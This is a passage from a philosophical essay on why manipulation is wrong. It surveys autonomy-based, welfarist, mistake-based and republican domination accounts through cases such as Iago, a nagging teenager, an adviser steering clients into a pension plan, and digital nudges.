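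This answer is reasonable, but it assumes that we can compare the two amounts, and it is not obvious how to weigh one flattered decision against a choice of careers. Her later approval does not settle the matter either, because she judges what he did with habits of reflection that she acquired in his course. On Christman's view, what matters is whether she would have resisted at seventeen if she had noticed what he was doing, and perhaps she would have. Still, she has had thirteen years to change direction, and it would be strange to say that her whole career is less her own because of how it started.

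Others reject the comparison. They hold that it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even if she ends up with more of it. On this view, the decision about the course belonged to the student, and the teacher had no right to take it over to improve her later decisions. But then he wronged her by violating the claim she had at the time to decide for herself, and we no longer have to work out whether she became less autonomous over her life as a whole.

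### A right against interference with the mind

Several philosophers and lawyers have recently argued that people do have such a claim. Ratoff, in *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (*Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy*, 2024), imagines a woman who has decided against a COVID-19 vaccination and is asleep in an airport departure lounge. A stranger points a magnetic device at her head and implants a desire to get vaccinated. When she lands, she rushes to get the injection. The desire caused her no suffering and she is now better protected against the disease, but the stranger has surely wronged her.

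Ratoff concludes that people have a right over their minds as well as their bodies, because interference with her body doesn't fully explain why the stranger's act was wrong. Her brain is part of her body, but so are her bowels. If he had used the device on them instead, so that she suddenly needed the toilet, he would have interfered with her body just as much, yet that would seem less wrong. Ratoff also borrows a case from Thomas Douglas and Lisa Forsberg, in which a barista slips a mild antidepressant into the coffee of a regular customer who looks gloomy. That seems worse than secretly giving a wheezing customer a mild asthma medicine.

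Such a right can't forbid every uninvited change to a person's mind, because a man who shouts a good argument from a soapbox may change the minds of people who never asked to hear it. In 2014, the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed that, roughly, the right rules out interventions that act directly on the brain and permits those that reach it through the senses. They recognised that subliminal advertising is a problem for this proposal because it reaches the brain through the senses. Ratoff instead proposes that people have a right to form their attitudes in the light of reasons that don't bypass their awareness.

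Ratoff understands "reasons" broadly. The smell of fresh bread is a reason to feel hungry, and presumably a man's cologne could be a reason to find him attractive. Even so, the right covers a lot. A 1978 television advertisement for the diet drink Tab showed beautiful people drinking it while a singer mentioned that it had only one calorie. The calorie count is a reason to buy the drink, but the beautiful faces probably aren't. Ratoff suggests that viewers may have waived their right by choosing to watch a channel that shows advertisements. That argument works less well for a billboard opposite somebody's house, because the person living there hasn't made a similar choice.

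In one respect the right covers too little to explain manipulation as a whole. Ratoff says that if you tell someone over the phone that you have dyed your hair black, you don't violate her right to mental autonomy, whether or not it is true, because your word gives her a reason that she is fully aware of. The same must apply to a great many of Iago's lies. So someone who adopts Ratoff's account will need another explanation for much ordinary trickery. (Ratoff does offer his account as a first pass.)

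Douglas, in *Protecting Minds* (2026), defends a similar right, arguing partly from cases and partly from the claim that if we own ourselves, we own our minds. On his view, the right protects us against some actions that change our mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons for and against the change. Covertly drugging someone is the clearest violation. But Douglas thinks subliminal images can also infringe the right, as can loot boxes in computer games, packages of random prizes that condition players to keep opening them.

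The vaccination case doesn't show whether these rights require any damage to autonomy. The traveller came to no harm, but one could argue that the stranger made a decision that she should have made for herself. In another of Ratoff's cases, someone uses the device to make you see flashes of colour while you sit at your desk. You know that they aren't real, they distract you for a moment, and they have no lasting effect. Ratoff thinks, on balance, that this violates your right to mental autonomy. Yet you govern your life as well as before, so a right of this kind can explain a wrong that damage to autonomy can't.

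The size of an interference still affects how serious the wrong is. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short piece about his book, Douglas compares mental interference to a breach of privacy, which may be worse when the information is more sensitive. An interference may likewise be worse when it changes an important mental state, meaning one that many other mental states depend on or that the person identifies with. Suppose someone slips a mood-lifting drug into your coffee, and over the next few days, partly because you feel less gloomy, you develop a passion for model trains. Douglas thinks the importance of your gloom affects how wrong this was, but he isn't sure whether the importance of your new passion does too. If it does, nobody could tell how serious the interference was until some time after it happened.

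## Can harm and bad outcomes explain the wrong?

The most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it hurts people. If the later effects of slipping someone a drug help to settle how wrong it was, perhaps the effects are what make such acts wrong. The widow loses her savings, and Othello loses his wife and later dies himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds relationships in which manipulation leads to subordination and abuse, and contracts that exploit the people who sign them.

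The simplest version of this explanation holds that manipulation is wrong only when, and only because, it harms the target. Few people, if any, defend this view, according to the encyclopedia. Manipulation sometimes helps people, and the view implies that in those cases it isn't wrong at all. This doesn't fit how people argue about nudges, which are deliberate, non-coercive changes to the way a choice looks, meant to steer the decision. People who object that a nudge is manipulative don't usually drop the objection when they hear that it does people good.

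The simple view also makes wrongness depend too much on luck. Tonya still had a complaint about the guilt trip even after it rained all weekend and her friends caught food poisoning. A defender could say that Irving acted wrongly because he was *likely* to harm her, just as drunk driving is wrong even when the driver gets home safely. This improves on the simple view and also covers failed manipulation, but it requires some reason to think that manipulation is generally dangerous, even when the manipulator means well.

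### Who knows best?

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) objects that manipulation insults people's dignity and is also likely to leave them with choices that don't serve them. He makes the second argument from the standpoint of a welfarist, who judges acts by how well people's lives go. An ordinary adult knows her own situation, constraints and tastes better than any outsider does. If an outsider informs her, she can combine what he tells her with what she already knows, but if he manipulates her, he interferes with that weighing and replaces her judgment with his guess about what suits her.

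Sunstein takes the premise from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) and the economist Friedrich Hayek. Mill wrote that ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's where their own lives are concerned. He thought that when society overrules them, it relies on general presumptions that may be false or not fit the case. Mill and Hayek were mainly worried about coercion, but Sunstein thinks the point applies equally to manipulation.

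He also suspects manipulators' motives. Someone who wanted to help could usually just explain, so choosing to manipulate instead suggests self-interest. For example, after the US Federal Reserve made a new rule on overdrafts, banks used slogans such as "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection" to encourage customers to opt in to costly overdraft programmes. People tend to dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and the slogan made saying no feel like a loss. It would have worked just as well on customers for whom the programme was a bad deal.

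To illustrate the argument, suppose an adviser steers 1,000 people into the same pension plan by playing on their fear of missing out. The plan suits 700 of them, but 800 would have picked a plan that suited them if left alone. A good fit is worth +100 to a person and a bad fit −100. The last row of the table shows the result if fewer than 800 would have chosen well.

| Invented case | Good fits | Bad fits | Total value |
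|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser steers everyone | 700 | 300 | 40,000 |
| People choose alone, and 800 choose well | 800 | 200 | 60,000 |
| People choose alone, and only 600 choose well | 600 | 400 | 20,000 |

If 800 of the adviser's clients would choose well on their own, steering costs the clients 20,000 in total. If only 600 would, the same trick gains them 20,000. Gains and losses cancel out at 700, so a verdict based on outcomes depends on whether the adviser or his clients know more about what suits them.

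The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. Even when steering gives a better total, it could leave as many as 300 people worse off, since they might have chosen well alone and now have a plan that doesn't suit them. They have an obvious complaint, but someone who would have picked the same plan anyway has lost nothing. On this argument, the most she can say is that the adviser took a risk with her pension.

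The adviser could also have explained the plans honestly. Suppose that only 600 people would choose well alone but a good explanation would raise the number to 750. Explaining is then worth 50,000, more than steering is. Sunstein accepts that manipulators sometimes have a good reason for not trying persuasion. There may be no time, or the person may be a child or very ill. He also thinks a welfarist could make a good case for frightening pictures on cigarette packets if they saved many lives that a plain statement of the facts would not.

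This argument covers pressure as well as trickery, because nagging and lying can both override a person's judgment about her own life. But it is not specific to manipulation. Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, makes the same objection to lies and to paternalistic coercion. A law that forced all 1,000 people into the adviser's plan would also yield 40,000, and the argument would count equally against it.

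### When the manipulator knows more

Sunstein imagines a manipulator who is benign, all-knowing and never mistaken, and concludes that on welfarist grounds such a person "should be celebrated". Sunstein therefore treats the norm against manipulation as a rule of thumb, which usually works well but can lead to serious errors when the manipulator is informed and cares about the other person. However, if people know that someone is manipulating them and hate it, he counts their distress as a loss of welfare like any other. The manipulator could try to keep the manipulation secret, but someone may expose it.

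Some advisers know more than the people they advise, and psychologists have found many ways in which people misjudge their own interests. Eldar Shafir (2015), in *Manipulated as a Way of Life*, goes further than Sunstein and argues that we should be more willing to manipulate for the good. He thinks that when well-meaning people hold back out of a misplaced respect for autonomy, they leave us exposed to people with worse intentions.

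In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) discusses "Choice Engines", AI systems that would help consumers overcome poor information and biases while leaving them free to choose otherwise. He warns that ill-informed or self-interested operators might use the same systems to exploit those weaknesses. Brendan McCord, in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, worries more about what happens if the systems work. He points out that if people should choose for themselves because they know best, the case for letting them choose weakens as the system comes to know them better than they know themselves.

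Consequentialists, who judge acts or rules by how good their results are, can reply that the adviser has to estimate his own reliability. Suppose he believes that his plan suits 900 people when it suits 700. He steers his clients because he expects this to yield 80,000, compared with 60,000 if they choose freely. They end up 20,000 worse off than if he had let them choose. He is more likely to make this mistake if he earns a commission on the plan, even if he is honest, because he may find it easy to notice the plan's good points.

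They can also point out that people learn by choosing. Suppose people choose a new plan every year and learn nothing when the adviser steers them. When they choose freely, only 600 choose well in the first year, but the others learn enough from their mistakes that 800 choose well every year after that. Free choice yields 20,000 in the first year and 60,000 in the second, so it catches up with steering after two years and is 20,000 ahead after three. These numbers are also invented. This reply is much weaker for choices people make only once, such as whether to have a particular operation.

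McCord fears that people who defer to a good adviser for years will lose the ability to judge whether they should still defer. He quotes Mill's remark that our mental and moral powers, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". His evidence includes a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice assignments and 17 per cent lower on exams they took without it. The study suggests that help can leave people less able to manage alone, but taking an exam is not much like working out what you want from life.

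In *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (2016) argues that manipulation is bad because it aims to prevent the kind of open-minded reflection that serves a person's own goals, or to prevent the choice she would make after it. So an adviser might do something bad even if he manipulated his client into choosing the right plan. But a welfarist still has to explain what that client lost by not reflecting. She plausibly lost practice at reflecting, though a client who always follows an honest adviser's recommendations also gets little practice.

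### A general rule against manipulation

One way to strengthen these replies is to judge manipulation by general rules rather than by the results of each act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) contrasts this approach with act consequentialism, according to which an act is wrong if some alternative would have done more good. For rule consequentialists, an act is wrong if it breaks a rule justified by its good consequences, usually the consequences of people generally accepting it. The well-informed adviser may then do wrong even though steering does more good this time. A rule that allowed people to manipulate whenever they knew better would probably work badly, because most would-be manipulators would think they knew better.

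The encyclopedia gives several reasons for not deciding case by case. People often don't know what the consequences of their acts will be, and finding out may be more trouble than the decision is worth. They also miscalculate, especially when biased or in a hurry. Most act consequentialists accept these reasons and recommend living by rules too. They would tell the adviser not to manipulate his clients. But if he manipulated them anyway and did more good than any alternative would have done, they would have to say that his act was not wrong.

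The rule itself is harder to specify. Sunstein thinks it would be "fussy and stern" to try to eliminate all manipulation in daily life, and a rule against every pout and insincere compliment would probably do more harm than good. So the rule needs exceptions, and the adviser may ask for one that covers people with a proven record and no commission. A rule consequentialist can refuse if nobody could reliably check who qualified. If somebody could, she would seem to have no reason to refuse, and would have to agree with Sunstein about the well-informed manipulator.

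The rule-based explanation also gives a strange account of the target's complaint. When Tonya finds out about the guilt trip, she will object mainly to what Irving did to her, not to his breaking a rule that is good for society. A rule consequentialist can answer that a good set of rules would also require him to apologise to Tonya, since she has the strongest motive to hold him to the rule. That identifies the right person, but many people will think Irving owes her an apology whether or not the practice of apologising to targets is useful.

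### Lost trust

Manipulation can also harm people other than its target. Suppose the patients in a town learn that one surgeon picks whichever survival figures will get them to agree to surgery. They may start to doubt what other surgeons tell them, and some may put off operations they need. Honest surgeons lose too, because they can't easily show that they are different. Greenspan treats violating trust as a second explanation of the wrong, alongside violating autonomy, and thinks the two support each other. Appealing to autonomy is most useful where the target seems to have a complaint of her own, whereas trust also matters to other people in the group.

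In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, the rule consequentialist Brad Hooker argues against deciding case by case because people who do so often find reasons to do what benefits themselves, which would make it hard for others to trust them. According to the encyclopedia, D. H. Hodgson argued in 1967 that trust would break down, while Peter Singer and David Lewis each argued in 1972 that it would not. One might think that people who cared about good results would also see the value of being trustworthy.

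The appeal to trust has the awkward implication that the surgeon does less wrong by hiding his manipulation well than by hiding it badly, because he damages nobody's trust if he is never caught. His patients would presumably think the opposite if they found out.

### How harm makes a wrong worse

Harm can still affect how serious the wrong is, even if it isn't what makes manipulation wrong. Suppose Irving uses the same words to make Tonya cancel a visit to her dying father, knowing that she may not get another chance. He wrongs her much more than before, and the obvious reason is that she loses much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calls it plausible that harm adds to the wrong.

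Stealing five pounds and stealing someone's life savings are both theft because the owner didn't agree to part with the money, but the amount affects how bad the theft is. Similarly, the widow's loss seems to make the manipulation worse, but it doesn't seem to be what makes it wrong. A salesman who sincerely believed in the investment and described it as accurately as he could might have cost her just as much, but she would not have had the same complaint against him.

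How the loss came about also matters. If she had understood the risk and taken it anyway, the salesman could say that she made her own decision. He can hardly say this if he manipulated her into it, so she has a reason to blame him for a loss that she might otherwise have had to accept as bad luck.

### Sunstein's proposed right

Sunstein thinks people have a moral right not to be manipulated. In *Manipulation As Theft*, he argues that Kantians and welfarists should both be prepared to accept this right, for different reasons, and that it should bind government officials as well as private companies. He is more cautious about a legal right, because manipulation is hard to define and a law against it could easily be too vague or too broad. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) would start by prohibiting only the most egregious practices, such as hiding important terms or automatically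 enrolling people in programmes that take their money and time.

In *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (The Guardian, 2025), Sunstein proposes that companies should not be allowed to charge customers under terms they never actively accepted, unless the customers would clearly have agreed. He would also ban hidden fees. The opening chapter of his 2025 book *Manipulation* describes a beach hotel that advertises rooms for "just $200 a night" and then adds $90 in fees. He compares the right not to be manipulated to the right to privacy, which the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed in 1890 without being entirely clear about what it included.

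The Morning Star's review of the book calls this approach "extremely limited", given how common manipulation is in advertising, lobbying and propaganda. Sunstein had already given a welfarist answer in 2015, arguing that manipulation is everywhere, that much of it does little or no harm, and that the burdens of regulating it would generally outweigh the benefits. That is a reasonable defence of a narrow law, but it doesn't show that the manipulation the law permits is morally acceptable.

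Sunstein calls the worst manipulation a form of theft, because the manipulator takes people's money or attention without their consent. This describes hidden fees well, but it is an odd comparison for a welfarist. If a thief empties someone's bank account, invests the money and returns twice as much, he has still stolen it. If manipulation is like theft in this respect, then even an all-knowing manipulator wrongs people, and the reason can't be that he leaves them worse off.

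## Does manipulation wrong people by corrupting what they believe and how they reason?

Suppose a financial adviser frightens his clients into a pension plan that happens to suit all of them. They are better off financially, but they bought it in a mild panic and believe it is safer than it is. Perhaps making their thinking worse is the wrong that explanations based on harm leave out. Robert Noggle has developed this idea since the 1990s, most recently in his 2025 book *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status*. Cohen rejects Noggle's view but calls it perhaps the most compelling one in the literature.

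### How a mind can fall short

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers whose ideal settings are the standards these states ought to meet. Ideally, a belief should be true and hold a person's attention only when it bears on her situation. A desire ought to match her judgment about what she has most reason to do. An emotion should suit the facts and draw her attention to whatever matters most. For Noggle, acting manipulatively means trying to move someone away from these settings, even if the attempt fails, just as a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it.

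The norm about attention explains how people can manipulate others with true statements. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit over the holidays while Jill's employer considers a large lay-off. Jack brings up the lay-off because Jill is easier to bully when she is anxious. She has good reason to worry about her job, but the lay-off is irrelevant to whose family they should visit.

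Iago interferes with nearly everything on Noggle's list. He begins with hints about Desdemona and Cassio, Othello's lieutenant, and the hints set Othello looking for evidence of an affair. Othello now notices things he would normally have ignored, such as a handkerchief of Desdemona's that turns up in Cassio's possession. He concludes that she is unfaithful. If she were, jealousy would be a fitting response, but she isn't, so his jealousy is misplaced. It also makes things worse, because emotions affect which questions people ask. A jealous man asks jealous questions, and Othello keeps finding more to be jealous about until he kills her. (Noggle says that Iago manages this without lying outright. In the play he does lie, for instance when he claims to have heard Cassio talk to Desdemona in his sleep, but the hints do much of the work.)

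Someone can use the same methods to move a person *towards* the ideal settings. If you describe starving children vividly so that a friend will feel as sorry for them as she should, you are working on her emotions, but Noggle calls this counselling, not manipulation. This lets him distinguish the frightening picture on a cigarette packet from Irving's guilt trip, though he has to decide whose idea of the right setting counts, and he chooses the influencer's.

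Cohen doubts that the direction of an influence settles whether it is manipulative. Someone can manipulatively rub in a man's guilt even if he has done something terrible and ought to feel guilty. Cohen also discusses Freud's account of transference, in which a patient redirects childhood feelings about a parent towards the therapist. As Cohen describes it, the therapist covertly takes on the parent's role and arouses the patient's love to uncover secrets she is hiding. She may end up healthier, but it is hard to deny that he manipulated her. Noggle could reply that her love was a faulty emotion while it lasted, even if it led to something better. That reply doesn't apply to the guilty man unless rubbing it in made him feel worse than he deserved to.

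### Nagging and weakness of will

Open pressure is harder to fit into this account. In 1996 Noggle treated sulking as another way to distort attention. In his example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and on Gretel's night Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. She already knew what he wanted, so he isn't telling her anything new. He hopes her sympathy will make his preference count for more than it should.

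By 2025 Noggle had a more general answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his Mistake Account holds that manipulative pressure works when and because the target acts akratically, meaning against her better judgment. The beginnings of this idea appear in his 1996 discussion of temptation. When Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread, Satan is trying to make him want the bread more than he wants to do what he believes is right, not to convince him that the fast is a bad idea.

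Suppose a teenager wants a new phone. On Monday his father thinks it over and decides that the boy is better off without one for another year. The boy asks again on Tuesday and Wednesday, with no new arguments. By Friday the father still thinks he should refuse, but he is tired and wants a quiet evening, so he says yes. Nobody has tricked him, and there is nothing wrong with his opinion about the phone, but he makes the mistake of not acting on it.

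If this is right, Iago and the teenager both induce a mistake. Iago corrupts Othello's judgment, while the teenager gets his father to act against a sound judgment. Noggle concludes that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad.

Cohen questions whether manipulative pressure works through weakness of will, and a change to the example shows why one might. Suppose the father had instead concluded that the phone would do the boy a little harm, while another month of nagging would spoil dinner for the whole family. He decides that buying it is now the best thing to do, and he buys it. He acts on his own judgment, which may well be correct. But the nagging still looks manipulative, and he may resent it just as much.

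Noggle could say that this father sensibly gave in because refusing had become worse for him than giving in, like someone who hands his wallet to a robber, and that any complaint he has is not about manipulation. Since Noggle defines manipulation by what the manipulator is trying to do, the verdict would then depend on whether the boy meant to wear his father down or to make refusing worse for him than giving in, and few teenagers have thought about which they mean to do. Another reply uses a distinction some philosophers draw between akrasia and weakness of will. They think a person can be weak-willed by giving up a resolution too easily, even if he has come to believe by then that giving it up is best. A father who resolved to hold out for a year and gave in after five days is plausibly weak in this sense. But this reply doesn't help with the parent who heard the children cheering for the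 camping trip and had made no such resolution.

### Manipulation without a mistake

Cohen has two further cases in which the target seems to make no mistake. In the first, Gabby doesn't mind whether she ends up with option A or D, but D would greatly benefit Daphne. Daphne gives Gabby good reasons to choose B. Once Gabby has settled on B, a move to C seems sensible, and after a while so does D. Daphne argues honestly at each step, and Gabby ends up with an option she was content with from the start. But Gabby never realises that Daphne planned the whole sequence.

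In the second, a beggar follows a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop. The father often gives to charity, but he prefers to give to organisations and would not have stopped in the street. Now his hand is in his pocket, his children are watching, and the chocolates look frivolous beside the beggar's need. He gives, as the beggar knew he would. Cohen argues that the father acts on his own values and feels nothing he shouldn't feel.

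These are good objections to Noggle's definition, but weaker objections to his explanation of what is bad about manipulation. It is not obvious that the beggar wronged the father, so someone who thinks manipulation is bad because of the mistakes it causes could say that the beggar was manipulative but did nothing bad. This is harder to say about Daphne. Gabby would probably be annoyed to learn about the plan, and since she didn't reason badly or lose anything, her annoyance seems to be about Daphne treating her as a pawn.

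A person can also cause mistakes deliberately without manipulating anyone. Cohen quotes the medieval philosopher Maimonides, who advised teachers to explain a difficult theorem somewhat inaccurately when pupils needed it to understand something easier. The teacher knowingly leads the pupils to believe something that isn't quite true for a time, but we don't usually think he manipulates them. Noggle can answer that the teacher is leading them towards the truth indirectly. That seems right, but we then have to judge the teaching as a whole rather than the false belief on its own.

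### Whether mistakes are the right kind of bad

Even if manipulation always involved a mistake, the mistake might not explain why people feel so violated when they find out. If Othello had misinterpreted a lost handkerchief on his own, he would have made the same mistake but had nobody else to blame.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen raises an objection of this kind, asking whether mistakes are bad in the right way to explain why manipulation is bad. The mistake can also be too small to explain it. If Hansel's sulking works, Gretel's mistake is to eat noodles on the wrong night. She has very little reason to regret the noodles, but she may mind quite a lot that he sulked to get his way.

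Noggle answered in a 1996 paper that rational agents as such aim to have true beliefs, to reason from what is relevant and to act on their conclusions. Our emotions matter to us as moral agents because they attach us to the people and projects we care about. Someone who tries to lead us astray is trying to defeat aims that belong to us as persons, which Noggle thought degrades us. This explains the grievance much better than the badness of a mistake does, and it also covers failed attempts such as Satan's. But on this account the wrong is a kind of disrespect, and the mistake is what the disrespectful person was trying to bring about.

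Noggle and Cohen have continued the argument in the Journal of Practical Ethics. The special issue editors, Gabriel De Marco and Ben Davies, planned four papers for September 2026, with each philosopher presenting his own view and commenting on the other's. Noggle's commentary is about Cohen's theory, so the plan did not include a separate reply to Cohen's criticisms of the Mistake Account. The next issue, due in March 2027, is to complete the debate with commentaries by four other philosophers.

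### Doubting oneself and doubting others

Gaslighting causes mistakes that make further mistakes likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it apparently involves tricking someone into misjudging how reliable her own judgment is. The word comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, in which a husband tries to convince his wife that she is losing her mind. Kate Abramson published a book on gaslighting in 2024.

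Suppose Irving promised to pay half of a bill and now denies it. If Tonya only believes him about the promise, she could still learn the truth from an old message. But if he persuades her that she is always misremembering things, she may not look for the message, or may assume she has misunderstood it. She will probably start checking things with Irving. The encyclopedia notes that gaslighting may leave its targets more open to later manipulation, and that feminist theorists use the concept to explain how women come to doubt their own judgment about reality.

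The Mistake Account handles this case rather well. Tonya's false belief is about herself and affects how she uses all her other beliefs, so it is not surprising that she would feel violated when she discovered what had happened. Othello has nearly the opposite problem, since he trusts his conclusions far too much.

Manipulation can also leave someone with a *true* belief that isn't knowledge. Imagine that Desdemona really was having an affair, with a man Iago had never heard of. Othello's belief that she was unfaithful would be true, but he would not know it, because the same handkerchief would have convinced him even if she had been faithful. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as a man who knows the way. He says knowledge is still worth more, because true opinions tend to run away unless we tie them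 down by working out the reason for them.

Manipulated beliefs are very easily lost. Suppose a mother invents a story to make her daughter afraid of a boyfriend who really is dangerous. The daughter is right to be afraid of him, but she may stop being afraid when she finds out that the story was false. Her mother could have told her something that would have held up when she checked it.

This doesn't require every influence to track the truth. Gorin counted as manipulative any method that does not reliably track reasons, and Cohen objects that a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder doesn't track them either. The pat might encourage her whether or not her work is good. But she isn't relying on it to judge her work, unlike the daughter, who relied on her mother to find out about the boyfriend.

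Someone who discovers that a friend has manipulated her must also decide how far to trust people in future. This is difficult because manipulation is harder to detect than lying. Noggle gives the example of Smith, who makes Jones angry. To tell whether this was manipulation, we would need to know how angry Smith thought Jones ought to be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected his words to have. She can't find all this out about everyone she deals with. If she becomes suspicious anyway, she will reject some good advice and disbelieve some sincere compliments. Her suspicion may be reasonable given what happened to her, but she will learn less from other people than she did before.

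### Persuading with true reasons

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, uses an example to test how much a persuader may leave out. Anna is trying to convince Bob of her strong pro-choice view on abortion. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make him hesitate, but she deliberately doesn't mention them because she thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion. Everything she does say is accurate, and she sincerely believes that a well-informed person would agree with her.

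Breakey calls this rational manipulation and thinks it probably wrongs Bob. Like Irving's guilt trip, Anna's strategy works only if its target doesn't know about it, and Bob presumably wants to decide based on everything he would consider relevant. She also fails to treat him as someone who can think the matter through with her. One could add that she gives up a chance to find out that she is wrong, since Bob might have seen something in those facts that she missed.

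According to Breakey, Anna does nothing manipulative if she runs out of time, or if she leaves the facts out to keep the discussion on track rather than to win it. The omission also isn't manipulative if Bob has a compelling reason to expect it. Jurors, for example, know that the rules keep some evidence from them, and customers know that a salesman won't list his product's faults. The difficult cases are those with unclear roles, as when Anna thinks of herself as an advocate and Bob thinks they are working out the answer together.

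On Noggle's account, it is hard to say what Anna does wrong. She wants Bob to believe what she thinks is true, and she withholds only what she thinks is misleading, which sounds more like counselling than manipulation. Noggle could reply that she induces one mistake. As Breakey notes, people who try to persuade others usually present themselves as giving a thorough case. Bob will therefore think he has heard the main points on both sides, and will be more confident than he should be. If Anna had said at the start that she was leaving some things out, Bob would not have made that mistake, and on Breakey's view she would not have been manipulating him.

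Rational persuasion can be pro tanto wrong even when the persuader withholds nothing. An acquaintance who explains why you should exercise more may openly give excellent reasons, but it may not be his place to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments about a decision that is entirely yours after you have made clear that you don't want to hear them. He is overstepping, though according to the encyclopedia he is probably not manipulating you. That could change if he continued until you agreed just to make him stop, because he would then have got his way as the teenager did, however good his arguments were.

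An argument can also be too difficult for the listener. Cohen imagines someone who presents a valid formal proof, expecting the listener to be unable to follow it and too embarrassed to admit this, even to himself. The listener ends up confused even though every line of the proof is correct.

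## Is manipulation a form of domination?

The explanations considered so far of why manipulation is wrong begin with something a manipulator does, such as telling a lie or sulking through dinner. Republican political philosophers begin with the power one person has over another, which they think can be objectionable even if he never uses it. For example, someone who keeps explaining why you should exercise is easy to avoid, unless he is your landlord or your only visitor.

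The republican idea of freedom comes from ancient Rome and has nothing to do with the American party. A free Roman was someone whom the law protected in a standard range of choices, whatever other people wanted. Philip Pettit explains in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that a slave, who had no such protection, was unfree however much latitude the master allowed. Pettit, who did much to revive the idea, called this kind of freedom "anti-power" in 1996 and "non-domination" a year later. Roughly, one person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in her choices and she doesn't control how he uses it. A master who lets his slave do as she likes doesn't interfere with her, but he still dominates her because he could change his mind at any time.

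Interference can also occur without domination. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens safely. The sailors interfered with him, but on his orders. Greenspan imagines a disloyal crew who use the opportunity to mutiny, in which case Ulysses no longer controls what they do to him.

### A power that nobody uses

Pettit counts manipulation as a kind of interference. According to Marianna Capasso's *Manipulation as digital invasion* (2022), he thinks it changes how a person's options look to her and calls the result "forming your will in the dark". So manipulation and domination can each occur without the other.

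Suppose Margaret is housebound and nearly blind. Her son Peter reads her letters, deals with the bank and decides which calls to put through. He is honest. But if he wanted her to change her will or fall out with her daughter, he could probably arrange it within a month, and she would never know. Nobody has manipulated Margaret, so she has no complaint about manipulation. A republican would still say that Peter's power over her makes her less free than she should be.

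If this is right, Peter's honesty doesn't solve the problem, just as a master's kindness doesn't free a slave. Margaret needs a neighbour who sometimes reads the letters, and a solicitor who sees her alone. Telling her how easily he could deceive her wouldn't help much either. In a passage that Capasso quotes, Pettit says that someone who learns of such a power and can do nothing about it remains under it, and is also inhibited by knowing about it. Margaret might, for example, start agreeing with Peter about everything to keep him happy.

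This describes something wrong with Margaret's situation, but it would be odd to say that Peter wrongs her by reading her letters accurately. If he began to lie, he would wrong her, in large part because of the lie. The republican can add that her dependence makes the lie worse, because she cannot detect it or stop him.

The idea may also cover too much, because anyone who knows another person well could manipulate her. A husband, for example, usually knows which remarks will make his wife feel guilty. Republicans can reply that domination comes in degrees. A wife who can answer back, talk to her friends and afford to leave is much less exposed than Margaret.

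### Invasion online

Capasso applies Pettit's theory to digital nudges, meaning features of a website or app that steer its users. Critics of these nudges often ask whether they are transparent. She thinks it matters more whether the people affected have any control over them. Using Pettit's term, she calls uncontrolled interference an "invasion", and proposes that a digital nudge is an invasion if at least one of these is true:

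- It conflicts with the user's own interests, as when it steers her into a fraud.
- It distorts options that matter in social life.
- It exposes her to misrepresentation that is not under control. One of Capasso's examples is an experiment in which Facebook altered many users' news feeds without telling them.
- It leaves her no way to check what is happening and counteract it.

A company could announce that it tracks its users and steers them towards whatever keeps them scrolling. Users would then know about the influence but might still be unable to do anything about it. Richard Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised nudges, proposed that institutions should not adopt policies they would be unwilling to defend in public. Capasso reports the objection that many companies defend theirs in public without difficulty. She prefers to give people ways to contest what companies do, through courts,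 watchdogs and an oversight body. This seems especially important when a company's influence threatens political equality. (*Digital Domination* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the power of AI companies over their users.)

In his chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's edited volume, Gorin connects domination with games. Suppose a language app counts how many days in a row you have used it, and you open it at midnight to save your streak, though you are too tired to learn anything. The streak rule has only an arbitrary connection with your reasons for learning Spanish, and Gorin suggests that this arbitrariness sometimes makes such schemes a form of domination. He doesn't object to all of them. He thinks the coins that recovering alcoholics earn for staying sober are manipulative but generally not wrong.

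Capasso's emphasis on control leaves a gap. Suppose an elected health board sends a leaflet that exaggerates the danger of missing a screening appointment. Voters approve of the campaign, and any citizen can challenge it in court. By Capasso's second test, the leaflet seems objectionable because it distorts an important choice. But she also says that freedom is compatible with manipulation as long as nobody has uncontrolled power to practise it. By that standard the leaflet may be acceptable, yet a woman who was terrified by it for a week could still say that the board should have told her the truth. Capasso calls her account political rather than ethical, so she may be content to leave this complaint to other theories.

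A trick by a stranger raises a similar problem. A man at a railway station tells you that he has lost his wallet and needs £12 to get home to his sick daughter. He has no daughter, but you give him the money and never see him again. If he dominated you for those two minutes, then so does every stranger who could lie to you convincingly. If he didn't, he wronged you without dominating you. Perhaps that shouldn't surprise us, since republicans treat domination as the primary *political* evil, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject.

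### The terms of a relationship

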